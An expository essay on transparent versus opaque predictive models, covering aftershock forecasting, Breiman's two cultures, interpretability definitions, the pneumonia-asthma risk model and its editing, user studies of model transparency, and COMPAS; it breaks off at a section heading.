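# Transparent models versus opaque predictive models

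## What a model is for, and what makes it transparent

A predictive model is a procedure that uses what people know about a case to estimate something they don't know. It might use a patient's test results to estimate their risk of death, or today's weather to estimate tomorrow's. Some people build models to understand the system behind the data, while others mostly want accurate estimates. A *transparent model* is one whose own workings a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or an equation. An *opaque model*, or black box, is either too complex for people to follow or kept secret by its owner. Statisticians, linguists and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether understanding or accuracy should come first, and over how much accuracy, if any, people give up by using a transparent model.

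Earthquakes offer a case where researchers have tried both kinds of model on the same data. After a large earthquake, seismologists divide the surrounding ground into cells and try to forecast which cells will have aftershocks. In 2018 DeVries and colleagues did this with a deep neural network, a program made of layers of small calculating units, each of which adds up its inputs with adjustable weights and passes the result on. The network had 13,451 adjustable numbers, and its inputs were 12 values describing the stress that the earthquake had put on the rock. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced all of it with a single unit, which amounts to one equation:

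$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 10.18 - 2.32\,\log_{10} r + 1.16\,\log_{10} d$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the cell to the ruptured fault and $d$ is the average slip on the fault, both in metres. Anyone with a calculator can run this model. For a slip of one metre, a cell 10 kilometres away scores 0.71 and a cell 100 kilometres away scores 0.19. Someone could also work through the network's 13,451 numbers by hand, but they would learn little about why a cell scored high.

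Both teams measured success by the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A positive case here is a cell that had aftershocks. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.85 and the equation 0.86. The AUC measures ranking and nothing else, so a high value does not make the scores trustworthy as probabilities. In this case they are not: of the cells that scored above 0.5, only 5.4% had aftershocks, with the network and the equation alike. (The researchers trained on a balanced sample of the two kinds of cell, and most real ground stays quiet.)

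It would be a mistake to conclude that earthquakes simply favour equations. The US Geological Survey bases its aftershock forecasts on a short formula that spreads the expected aftershocks evenly in all directions. Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, beat that formula on sequences from around the world, using a large network that reproduces the way real aftershocks line up along faults. On daily earthquakes in southern California, though, the same kind of network only drew level with a well-tuned older equation, ETAS (the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model):

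$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_j<t} k(m_j)\,g(t-t_j)$$

The rate of earthquakes at time $t$ is a constant background $\mu$ plus a contribution from every past earthquake $j$, which is larger for bigger magnitudes $m_j$ and fades with time. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, fed quantities from this equation into a neural network. The combined model predicted the timing of earthquakes better than the equation or the network alone, but it did not consistently predict their magnitudes better than the standard statistical law.

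Neither transparent nor opaque models have proved better in general, so the choice depends on whether a model is meant mainly to help people understand a system or mainly to predict it well.

### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman took up this question after thirteen years as a consultant. One of his jobs was to use a compound's mass spectrum, a chart of the fragments it breaks into, to tell whether the compound contained chlorine. The standard statistical formulas fitted the problem badly. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, classified 95% of compounds correctly. When he described the method to a friend who was a prominent statistician, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

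Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, used that question to characterize one of two cultures in statistics. He describes nature as a box that takes in inputs and produces outcomes. In the data modelling culture, the statistician assumes a form for what happens inside (a straight-line relation plus random noise, say), estimates its parameters, and draws conclusions from them. In the algorithmic modelling culture, the analyst treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on data held back for testing. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, and he thought the first group was harming the field.

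Breiman objected in part that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it poorly. The usual checks give little protection against this. He once simulated data with seven inputs and controlled amounts of nonlinearity, and standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme.

Breiman's random forest method grows many decision trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and combines their predictions by vote. On a test of recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet, a single tree had an error rate of 12.4% and a forest 3.4%. The gain was smaller on a diabetes data set, where the error rate fell from 25.3% to 24.2%. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He thought that accuracy and simplicity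 were in conflict, and that the sound course was to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model worked.

Breiman also argued that the opaque model could teach people more. His example used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 facts about each. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression, the same family of equation as the one for aftershocks, was wrong for 17.4%, and a forest for 12.3%. Judging by the regression's coefficients, variables 7 and 11 were the important ones, yet a regression on those two alone was wrong for 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. To find which variables mattered to the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and counted the extra errors. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone was wrong for 14.3%.

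This example is good evidence that a readable coefficient can mislead, but weaker evidence that opaque models are better. The regression misclassified about eight more patients than the forest. Breiman also reports that a logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, which closed a third of the gap, although he knew to try that variable alone only because of the forest's results.

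In a reply printed by the journal, David Cox, the Oxford statistician behind the most common model of survival times, disagreed with the main thrust of Breiman's paper. He accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical black box is sometimes better, as in short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. But often, he wrote, people need predictions under conditions quite different from those that produced the data. His examples were the future course of the variant CJD epidemic in Britain, and what would happen to American cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is now called *distribution shift*. Held-back test data can't reveal it, because they come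 from the same source as the training data.

Breiman agreed on that point. He wrote that when the data are not enough to answer the question, it is reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist and knowledge of the subject. But he did not accept that work on every problem should start with a data model. Geneticists were already measuring thousands of genes in a few dozen patients, and astronomers were cataloguing two billion objects. He saw no way to begin such work with a formal model.

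Brad Efron of Stanford was friendlier but warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning "the dull old standard". The aftershock network is an example. DeVries and colleagues compared its AUC of 0.85 with 0.58 for the classical stress measure, but Mignan and Broccardo point out that members of the same team had already reached about 0.85 with other simple stress measures in 2017. More recently, in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a network's lead over a linear baseline disappeared once the baseline had a separate constant for each map cell.

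Efron also doubted that prediction alone is often enough. The post office is happy with any program that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor behind the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. "The whole point of science is to open up black boxes", Efron wrote. Breiman answered that physics, too, had moved from simple models to complex ones, since general relativity is much harder to understand than Newton's equations. The analogy is not close, because physicists know what each term in the equations of general relativity stands for, while nobody knows what each of the thousands of splits in a forest stands for.

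Twenty years later, the line between the two cultures seems less clear. Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, says both take the same approach, building something complicated to get as close to the data as possible. He sees the real alternative as accepting that no model will be correct and settling for a simple, robust summary such as an average treatment effect. He thinks Breiman was right about open-ended prediction but wrong to dismiss Bayesian methods (which start from prior probabilities and revise them in light of data), because a Bayesian can use a model to predict without believing it is true. *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots* (2021), a commentary by a Cambridge statistician, calls the boundary very blurry, "if not nonexistent", and emphasizes the model's purpose. When clients at the author's statistics clinic ask how to fit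 a model to their data, they are first asked why they want to fit it.

### Chomsky, Norvig and what counts as success

The dispute was sharper over language. At a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky granted that statistical models of language had some successes, along with many failures, but he objected to how success was judged: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data." He knew of nothing like it in the history of science. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig interprets Chomsky as saying that accurate description is butterfly collecting, and that science looks for underlying principles.

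Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he gave them up for probabilities. He concedes that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time, and that engineering success is evidence for a scientific model but not proof of it. He also accepts Chomsky's old argument against the simplest statistical models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such a model cannot make "fiddles" agree with "she" if enough repetitions of "ever" come between them. But that argument rules out only one family of statistical models. Chomsky also argued that statistics could not separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings, using the example "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical but meaningless sentence that nobody had uttered before. Norvig trained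 a crude model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it rated the sentence about 10,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order.

Norvig's best small example is the spelling rule "i before e, except after c". In a trillion words of English text, always writing "ie" rather than "ei" is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after c" lowers that to 75%, because of words like "science" and "society". The rule is easy to remember and seems to offer insight. A table of letter sequences could be far more accurate, though Norvig admits that it would offer no concise insight into how spelling works.

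Norvig was right that statistical models of language would succeed, as present-day language models show. Whether this success explains language is a separate question, and on that he concedes more than his tone suggests. He writes that algorithmic modelling describes what happens but does not explain why.

Another of his examples shows how an answer to "why" can be useful in practice. If each of $n$ Supreme Court justices shakes hands with every other, there are $n(n-1)/2$ handshakes. A table with ten entries, for courts of zero to nine justices, gives the same numbers, so no test on those ten cases could distinguish it from the formula. If Congress then adds a tenth justice, the formula gives 45 but the table has no entry, which illustrates Cox's point about changed conditions.

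### Why a false model can predict better

Chomsky and Norvig agree that description differs from insight. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) shows how this difference affects the way models are built. She uses "explaining" to mean testing a causal theory and "predicting" to mean estimating the outcomes of new cases. One of her examples is a study of what determines the final price in 461 eBay coin auctions. The researchers left out the number of bidders, although it affects the price, because bidders' choices determine that number and including it would distort the estimates of the effects under study. Someone forecasting the price midway through an auction would include the number of bids so far.

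Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, and every model has some of each. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy was false, but navigators kept using it.

The mathematics behind this is short. Imagine drawing many samples of data, fitting the same kind of model to each, and using every fitted model to predict a new case. The average squared error splits into three parts:

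$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Noise is the scatter in the outcome that no model could predict. Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the true average outcome, and it comes from giving the model the wrong form. Variance measures how much the predictions change when the model is estimated from a different sample. A researcher testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, but a forecaster cares only about the total error and will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

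Suppose the truth is $y = \beta_1 x_1 + 0.2\,x_2 + \text{noise}$, where the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the noise has variance 4, and the researcher has 50 observations. A model that leaves out $x_2$ is false, and the omission adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ of squared bias on average. But estimating each coefficient from 50 observations adds about $4/50 = 0.08$ of variance, and the false model has one fewer coefficient to estimate. Its expected squared error is therefore about 4.12, compared with about 4.16 for the true model.

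The advantage is small and it depends on the amount of data. Variance shrinks as observations accumulate, while the bias stays at 0.04. At 100 observations the two models tie, and at 1,000 the true model wins, because leaving out $x_2$ then saves only 0.004 of variance. In the general result that Shmueli reports, dropping $q$ inputs pays when

$$q\sigma^2 > \beta_2' X_2'(I-H_1)X_2\,\beta_2$$

The left side is the number of dropped inputs times the noise variance. The right side takes the part of the dropped inputs' contribution that the remaining inputs cannot reproduce, squares it for each observation, and adds up the squares. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is about $50 \times 0.04 = 2$. Dropping inputs therefore tends to help when the data are noisy or scarce, when the dropped inputs have small effects, or when they overlap heavily with the ones that stay. Breiman's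 hepatitis data, with 155 patients and 19 variables, may be such a case, since a logistic regression on one variable made fewer errors than a regression on all of them.

With enough data, a flexible model predicts better than one whose form is too simple, because more data cannot remove the bias that the simple form causes. Large opaque models are subject to the same formula, and Efron pointed out in his reply to Breiman that they must be trading bias for variance somewhere inside. This trade is usually called regularization, in which the training method estimates a great many parameters but limits how closely they fit noise. The formula also shows that the model with better predictions is not necessarily the truer one, though people often infer that it is.

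### Three senses of transparency

A model can thus be easy to read but false, and in the worked example such a model is also the better predictor. "Easy to read" still needs a definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers were calling models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished three things they might mean.

In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculations in reasonable time. Lipton calls this *simulatability*, and the aftershock equation has it. *Decomposability* is weaker and requires only that each part make sense on its own. A large decision tree can be decomposable even if nobody could hold the whole tree in mind, as long as every branching point corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over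 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Breiman trained a small one 100 times on simple data, from different random starting points, and got 32 different solutions with about equal error.

Later authors have kept the scheme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges the senses as nested levels, so that a model simple enough to simulate also has the other two kinds of transparency. That seems too strong, because a person can work through a network of five weights on paper without any assurance about where a second training run would end up. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares readable models, still sorts them by Lipton's senses and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simple enough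 to simulate.

The cap matters because no type of model is inherently transparent. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, which makes their individual weights hard to interpret.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model that a separate method produces after training. One common kind, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image where a change would most alter the output. Explaining a model this way doesn't require giving up any accuracy, but the explanation may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not correctly report what the model computes. Lipton describes a system in which one program learns to play a game and a second learns to put the first one's strategy into words. The second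 program trains on explanations from human players, so it can produce plausible reasons that have little to do with how the first one chose its moves. Lipton adds that people, too, may reach decisions by one process and explain them by another.

Post-hoc explanation of an opaque model can still help researchers find a transparent one that could replace it, as happened with aftershock prediction. DeVries and colleagues found that a few standard measures of stress accounted for most of their network's behavior. Mignan and Broccardo put one such measure into a single unit with two adjustable numbers and matched the network's AUC. They then built the version with distance and slip.

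A person can fully understand a transparent model without understanding the world it describes. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Anyone can read that weight, but a person who takes it for the effect of the vaccine may get even the direction wrong.

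Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, gives an example from chemistry in which a correct equation leaves the mechanism undetermined. A molecule attaches to its target at one rate and comes off at another. Once the process settles, the share of targets with a molecule attached depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Doubling both rates leaves the settled amounts unchanged, although the system reaches them twice as fast. A researcher who has measured only settled amounts can therefore understand every term of the equation and accurately predict new measurements of the same kind without knowing how fast the binding happens. Knowing why the slower and faster systems settle at the same amounts at least suggests that measuring early, before the binding levels off, would tell them apart.

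## Pneumonia risk: finding a dangerous error in a readable model

A readable weight with a misleading sign, like the one on vaccination in Lipton's flu example, turned up in a real medical project in the mid-1990s. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. One reason was that hospital care cost, on average, 18 to 28 times as much as home care, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). Hospitals are also risky for people with weak immune systems. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) lists the kinds of model the project tried, including logistic regression, neural networks and systems of if-then rules.

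The neural networks did best. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that the networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second data set the lead was only about 0.02. The wider gap appears to come from the smaller set, which had 2,287 patients and counted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. The outcome in the larger set was death in hospital. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on that set and found that all the error rates were within 1% of each other. The networks' advantage at predicting deaths alone therefore seems to have been small.

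The rule learner was less accurate than the networks, but people could read what it produced. One rule put pneumonia patients with a history of asthma at lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. That contradicts what doctors know about asthma, yet the rule described the data correctly. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital then used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would lose the care that had kept them alive. (The explanation is plausible, but a later account puts it less firmly. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, a team that includes Caruana, write only that researchers suspect asthmatics got care earlier.)

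The researchers assumed that the networks had the same flaw. They knew several ways to repair it, such as deleting the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. They worried more about patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and a network could then rate pregnancy as protective. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had the asthma problem too, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

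Someone could have checked a neural network for the asthma flaw by switching the asthma input on and off and comparing the predicted risk. But people run such a test only if they already suspect a problem, and in this case the suspicion came from reading the rules.

### An additive model of the same patients

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger data set, which covers 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, with 46 facts about each. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352, the same division as in the 1990s. They used an *additive model*, which adds up one curve per input and, in this version, a few terms for pairs of inputs:

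$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, and the left side is its log odds. The constant $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve showing how much one fact about the patient adds to the log odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

Anyone can add up a patient's risk score. A death rate of 10.86% corresponds to a baseline of about −2.1. For a patient aged 86, the age curve adds 0.35 points, which brings the total to −1.75, or a 15% chance of death. Very low diastolic blood pressure can add up to one more point, which would raise the chance to about 32%. For a patient under 50 with nothing else unusual, the age curve subtracts 0.27 from the baseline, and the chance is under 9%.

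The curves come from boosting, a method that builds a model out of many small corrections. At the start every curve is flat, so all patients get the same predicted risk. The program then picks one input, say age, and fits a small decision tree to the errors so far, using age alone. The tree might ask only whether the patient is over 67 and give the average error on each side. The program adds a small fraction of that answer to the age curve:

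$$f_j(x_j) \leftarrow f_j(x_j) + \eta\,T_j(x_j)$$

$T_j$ is the new tree and $\eta$ is a small step size, such as 0.01. The program moves on to the next input, recalculates the errors, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Since each tree uses a single input, the trees for age add up to one function of age, which can be plotted however many trees there are. The researchers repeated the procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the spread between resamples to calculate error bars for each curve. A model with curves fitted this way is now called an *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM.

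Age raises the risk for most patients, but among patients with cancer the youngest are at the highest risk, perhaps because their cancers began in childhood and never responded to treatment. Adding an age curve to a cancer curve can't reproduce this pattern, so the model also needs terms for pairs of inputs. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes how the program chooses the pairs. It freezes the single-input curves and computes the error they leave. Forty-six inputs make $46 \times 45/2 = 1{,}035$ possible pairs, and a fast approximate method ranks them by how well each would account for that error. The program then fits the top few by boosting, as it did the curves. For pneumonia it kept ten, the number that did best in repeated tests on held-out parts of the training data. People read each pair term as a heat map. The finished model had 56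 terms, made up of the 46 curves and the ten pair terms.

Caruana and colleagues compared it with other methods, and did the same for a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
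| Additive model, single inputs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table has no neural network in it, which is odd given that the story began with one. If the networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, their AUC was around 0.86, level with the additive model. That is an inference from two rounded figures and nobody should lean on it. The order within the pneumonia column is not very secure either. With some 470 deaths among the test patients, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01 by the usual approximation, although differences between models tested on the same patients are less noisy than that. The table does support a weaker claim, that the readable model gave up no accuracy against the opaque ones tested here. (Comparisons across hundreds of data tables are a better guide to how often that happens.)

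Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression may come from the shape of its curves. In the 1990s, medical experts divided inputs such as age into ranges, and the logistic regression in the table used those ranges. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The readmission model is readable in a weaker sense. It has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, so it is at best decomposable in Lipton's scheme, and nobody could simulate it. Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than trying to present the whole model. One patient at high risk had been admitted to hospital 19 times in the previous 12 months.

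### Reading and editing the curves

The asthma pattern was still there, as a graph with two levels, the lower one for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons, and nobody on the 1990s project had noticed either pattern. The graph for heart rate showed high risk at very low and very high rates but had no patients between 40 and 120, because whoever compiled the data had recorded normal heart rates as zero. According to a note to the list of variables in the 1997 study, a zero can mean either that the value was normal or that nobody wrote it down.

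The age curve rises in small jumps at 67 and 86 and drops after 100. Retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance or activity, and the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 less aggressively. The jumps could also be noise, especially the later ones, where there are few patients. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers a quicker way to check for noise. Its method replaces the running sum of trees with a moving average, which allows confidence intervals for each curve to be derived without refitting the model on resampled data. An interval can show that a jump is probably not chance, but not whether retirement or doctors' habits caused it.

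Because the model only adds its terms together, an editor can change one curve without changing the others. Wang and colleagues built a tool for this, GAM Changer, and used it on the pneumonia data. A researcher made the edits on a shared screen while a physician and two others discussed them. They set the risk of patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients, because the physicians feared that the drop in predicted risk would deprive very old people of care. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model wrongly predicted death for two more survivors among them. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The group smoothed the jump in risk at age 86 by drawing a straight line from 81 to 87. Finally, they flattened the asthma graph, which gives asthmatics an average risk. They called this conservative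 because one could argue for an above-average risk.

A physician on the team edited a second model, which predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had a spike in risk at a body temperature of 96°F, which has no physiological explanation, and several dips in risk at high fever. The physician removed them, saying, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

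Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists edit a loan model, and one objected that anyone with the tool could add whatever relationship they wanted. The tool partly addresses this by recording every edit and showing its effect on accuracy. But accuracy on old data is a poor test of the most important edit, correcting the asthma pattern. That pattern helps a model predict deaths in those data, so a good correction is likely to lower measured accuracy slightly, as an ignorant edit would. Both the case for the asthma edit and any decision about how far to raise the line depend on medical knowledge from outside the data.

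### Deaths under existing care

In his slides Caruana calls the unedited model correct for actuarial use. A health insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care that hospitals provide, and asthmatics under that care do die less often. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs a different quantity, namely

$$P(\text{death if sent home}\mid x) - P(\text{death if admitted}\mid x)$$

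for a patient with characteristics $x$. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care but 20% would die at home, while for some other group of patients the figures are 10% in hospital and 11% at home. A model of deaths under existing care ranks the asthmatics as the safer group to send home. In fact, sending them home would cost 15 lives per hundred, compared with one in the other group.

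The problem extends beyond asthma. All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so no model fitted to the data can learn directly what happens to patients whose doctors send them home. Some of the inputs are also unavailable when a doctor decides whether to admit a patient, because the hospitals recorded the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours of the stay. Asthma drew attention because the sign of its effect was obviously wrong. If intensive treatment had halved the apparent danger of some other condition, that condition's graph would have looked reasonable and nobody would have edited it.

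Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, attributes the asthma pattern to a missing variable. Instead of editing the model by hand, he suggests adding an input for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, and retraining. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk. This is better than hand editing if the new variable captures the difference in care. It works less well if nearly all asthmatics got the special care, since the data would then include few who didn't.

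Deleting the asthma input before training is worse than correcting its curve later. Without that input, the fitting procedure uses whatever correlates with it, so part of the asthma effect could move into the curve for wheezing, where it would be harder to spot. Caruana therefore advises people to train with suspect inputs included and edit their curves afterwards.

Correlation can also make a single graph misleading, and these data have an extreme case. The variable list in the 1997 study includes ten diseases, asthma among them, followed by a count of how many of the ten the patient has. Suppose someone adds 0.1 to the score for having each disease and subtracts 0.1 times the count from the curve for the count. A patient with asthma and diabetes gains 0.2 points and loses 0.2, and likewise nobody else's prediction changes. The two models are identical in everything they predict, but their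 asthma graphs differ, and with a larger number than 0.1 the asthma effect would even change sign. How the additive model divides the effect between the two graphs depends on the fitting procedure. An editor who flattens the asthma graph therefore still leaves asthma with some influence through the count. (None of this makes the original discovery an illusion, since the rule learner compared asthmatics with pneumonia patients in general.)

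Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves describe correlations, and that adding or removing an input and retraining the model would change some of the other curves.

### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

Researchers and doctors caught the asthma rule while examining the model before its use. Someone using a transparent model one case at a time may not notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people notice such errors in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

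Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups each got a different version of the model, which used either two or eight facts about the apartment and either showed or hid its weights. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose the weights and apartments so that the two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded predictions on ordinary apartments and differed only in presentation.

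After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments tested whether participants would follow the model when it was wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

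People who saw the weights of the two-input model were clearly better at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-input model ($p = 0.5$). Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed *closer* to the inflated price than people who could not ($p = 0.003$). A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

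The researchers suspected that the displayed numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, tested the idea directly by warning half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less if they got no warning, but among those who were warned, there was no significant difference between visible and hidden weights.

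The participants were laypeople guessing prices for a flat fee of a dollar or two, so the results may not carry over to doctors. They are still a strong reason to doubt that transparency alone makes users vigilant. The most detailed display, with eight visible weights, led to the worst performance in the first two experiments (a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance), and the pneumonia model has 56 terms. But the researchers could design the three-bathroom trap because they had read the model's weights and seen that it overvalued bathrooms. Reading a model for faults, with time to think about odd cases, differs from glancing at it while making a decision. The results suggest that a hospital should have experts read the model beforehand, and that doctors in the ward should enter their own estimate first, on a screen that flags unusual patients.

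### The case for testing accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London draws a different lesson from the asthma story. He points out that doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. London would treat a predictive model rather like a drug. He thinks its developers should name the specific decision it is for, measure its accuracy on that decision, and test it against standard care in prospective trials. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because choosing a simpler model when it is less accurate means more wrong diagnoses.

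London argues that the model was right about deaths among asthma patients under standard practice. The mistake would have been to use it for a decision that the data could not support. A readable model may even encourage that mistake, because people who understand an association are tempted to treat it as a cause.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) objects to the demand for interpretability more generally. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that interpretability is in many cases only a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. People who treat it as the goal overlook other ways to achieve those ends. She also distinguishes causes from justifications. In Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, tracing how a network reached its output is like asking a person for their reasons and hearing how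 their neurons fired. That objection has less force against an additive model, whose terms are medical facts such as age and blood pressure. But the sum still shows how the model arrived at a risk of 32%, and a doctor has to judge whether that is a good reason to admit someone.

London is right about the causal error, and his proposal would probably have exposed it, since a trial of the actual admission decision would compare patients sent home with patients admitted. But a trial that relied on the uncorrected model could have sent asthmatics home, and the Pittsburgh project was preparing for a clinical trial when the rule came to light. Testing the model's accuracy on held-out patients did not reveal the error, because those patients had received the same care as the rest. Reading the model was an easy check that came before anyone was at risk. It also serves one of the purposes Krishnan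 wants people to name, which is finding errors before they hurt someone.

His argument about accuracy depends on the size of the gap between the transparent and opaque models. On the larger data set the additive model was at least as accurate as the opaque models in the comparison, so a hospital choosing it would have lost no measurable accuracy. Switching to logistic regression in the 1990s may have lost a good deal of accuracy on the smaller data set, if the figures of 0.86 and 0.77 are a fair guide. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, who worked with that set, thought that even small improvements in prediction would matter for a disease with about four million American cases a year.

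Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that patients benefit from a model only through what doctors do with it. A less accurate model that doctors understand may therefore lead to better health than a more accurate one that they misuse or ignore, and the lethal prejudice London describes could instead be the preference for the accurate black box. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly ties the harm of opacity to two practical questions, whether a model will work on new patients and whether doctor and model decide well together. Trials can test both. The apartment experiments are a reason not to assume that transparency improves joint decisions, because participants understood the two-input model better but did not make better use of it.

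## Predicting reoffending: when a short list of rules does as well

The pneumonia researchers could test every model they considered because they had built them all, but courts and parole boards in the United States have widely used a risk score whose formula is a trade secret. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now Equivant, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It uses more than 130 inputs, many from a questionnaire. Some questions are about how often the person has moved house in the past year, whether drugs are easy to get in their neighbourhood, and whether a parent ever went to prison.

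The more answers a model needs, the more likely it is that one will be entered wrongly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that typing errors in COMPAS seem to be common and have sometimes decided who got bail. She also blames unaccountable models for wrongful denials of parole. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake ($1-0.99^{130}$), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A prisoner who spots a wrong answer can't work out how much it raised the score, because COMPAS's formula is secret.

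COMPAS is opaque only because it is secret. Experts designed the model by hand, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it.

### Three rules from Broward County

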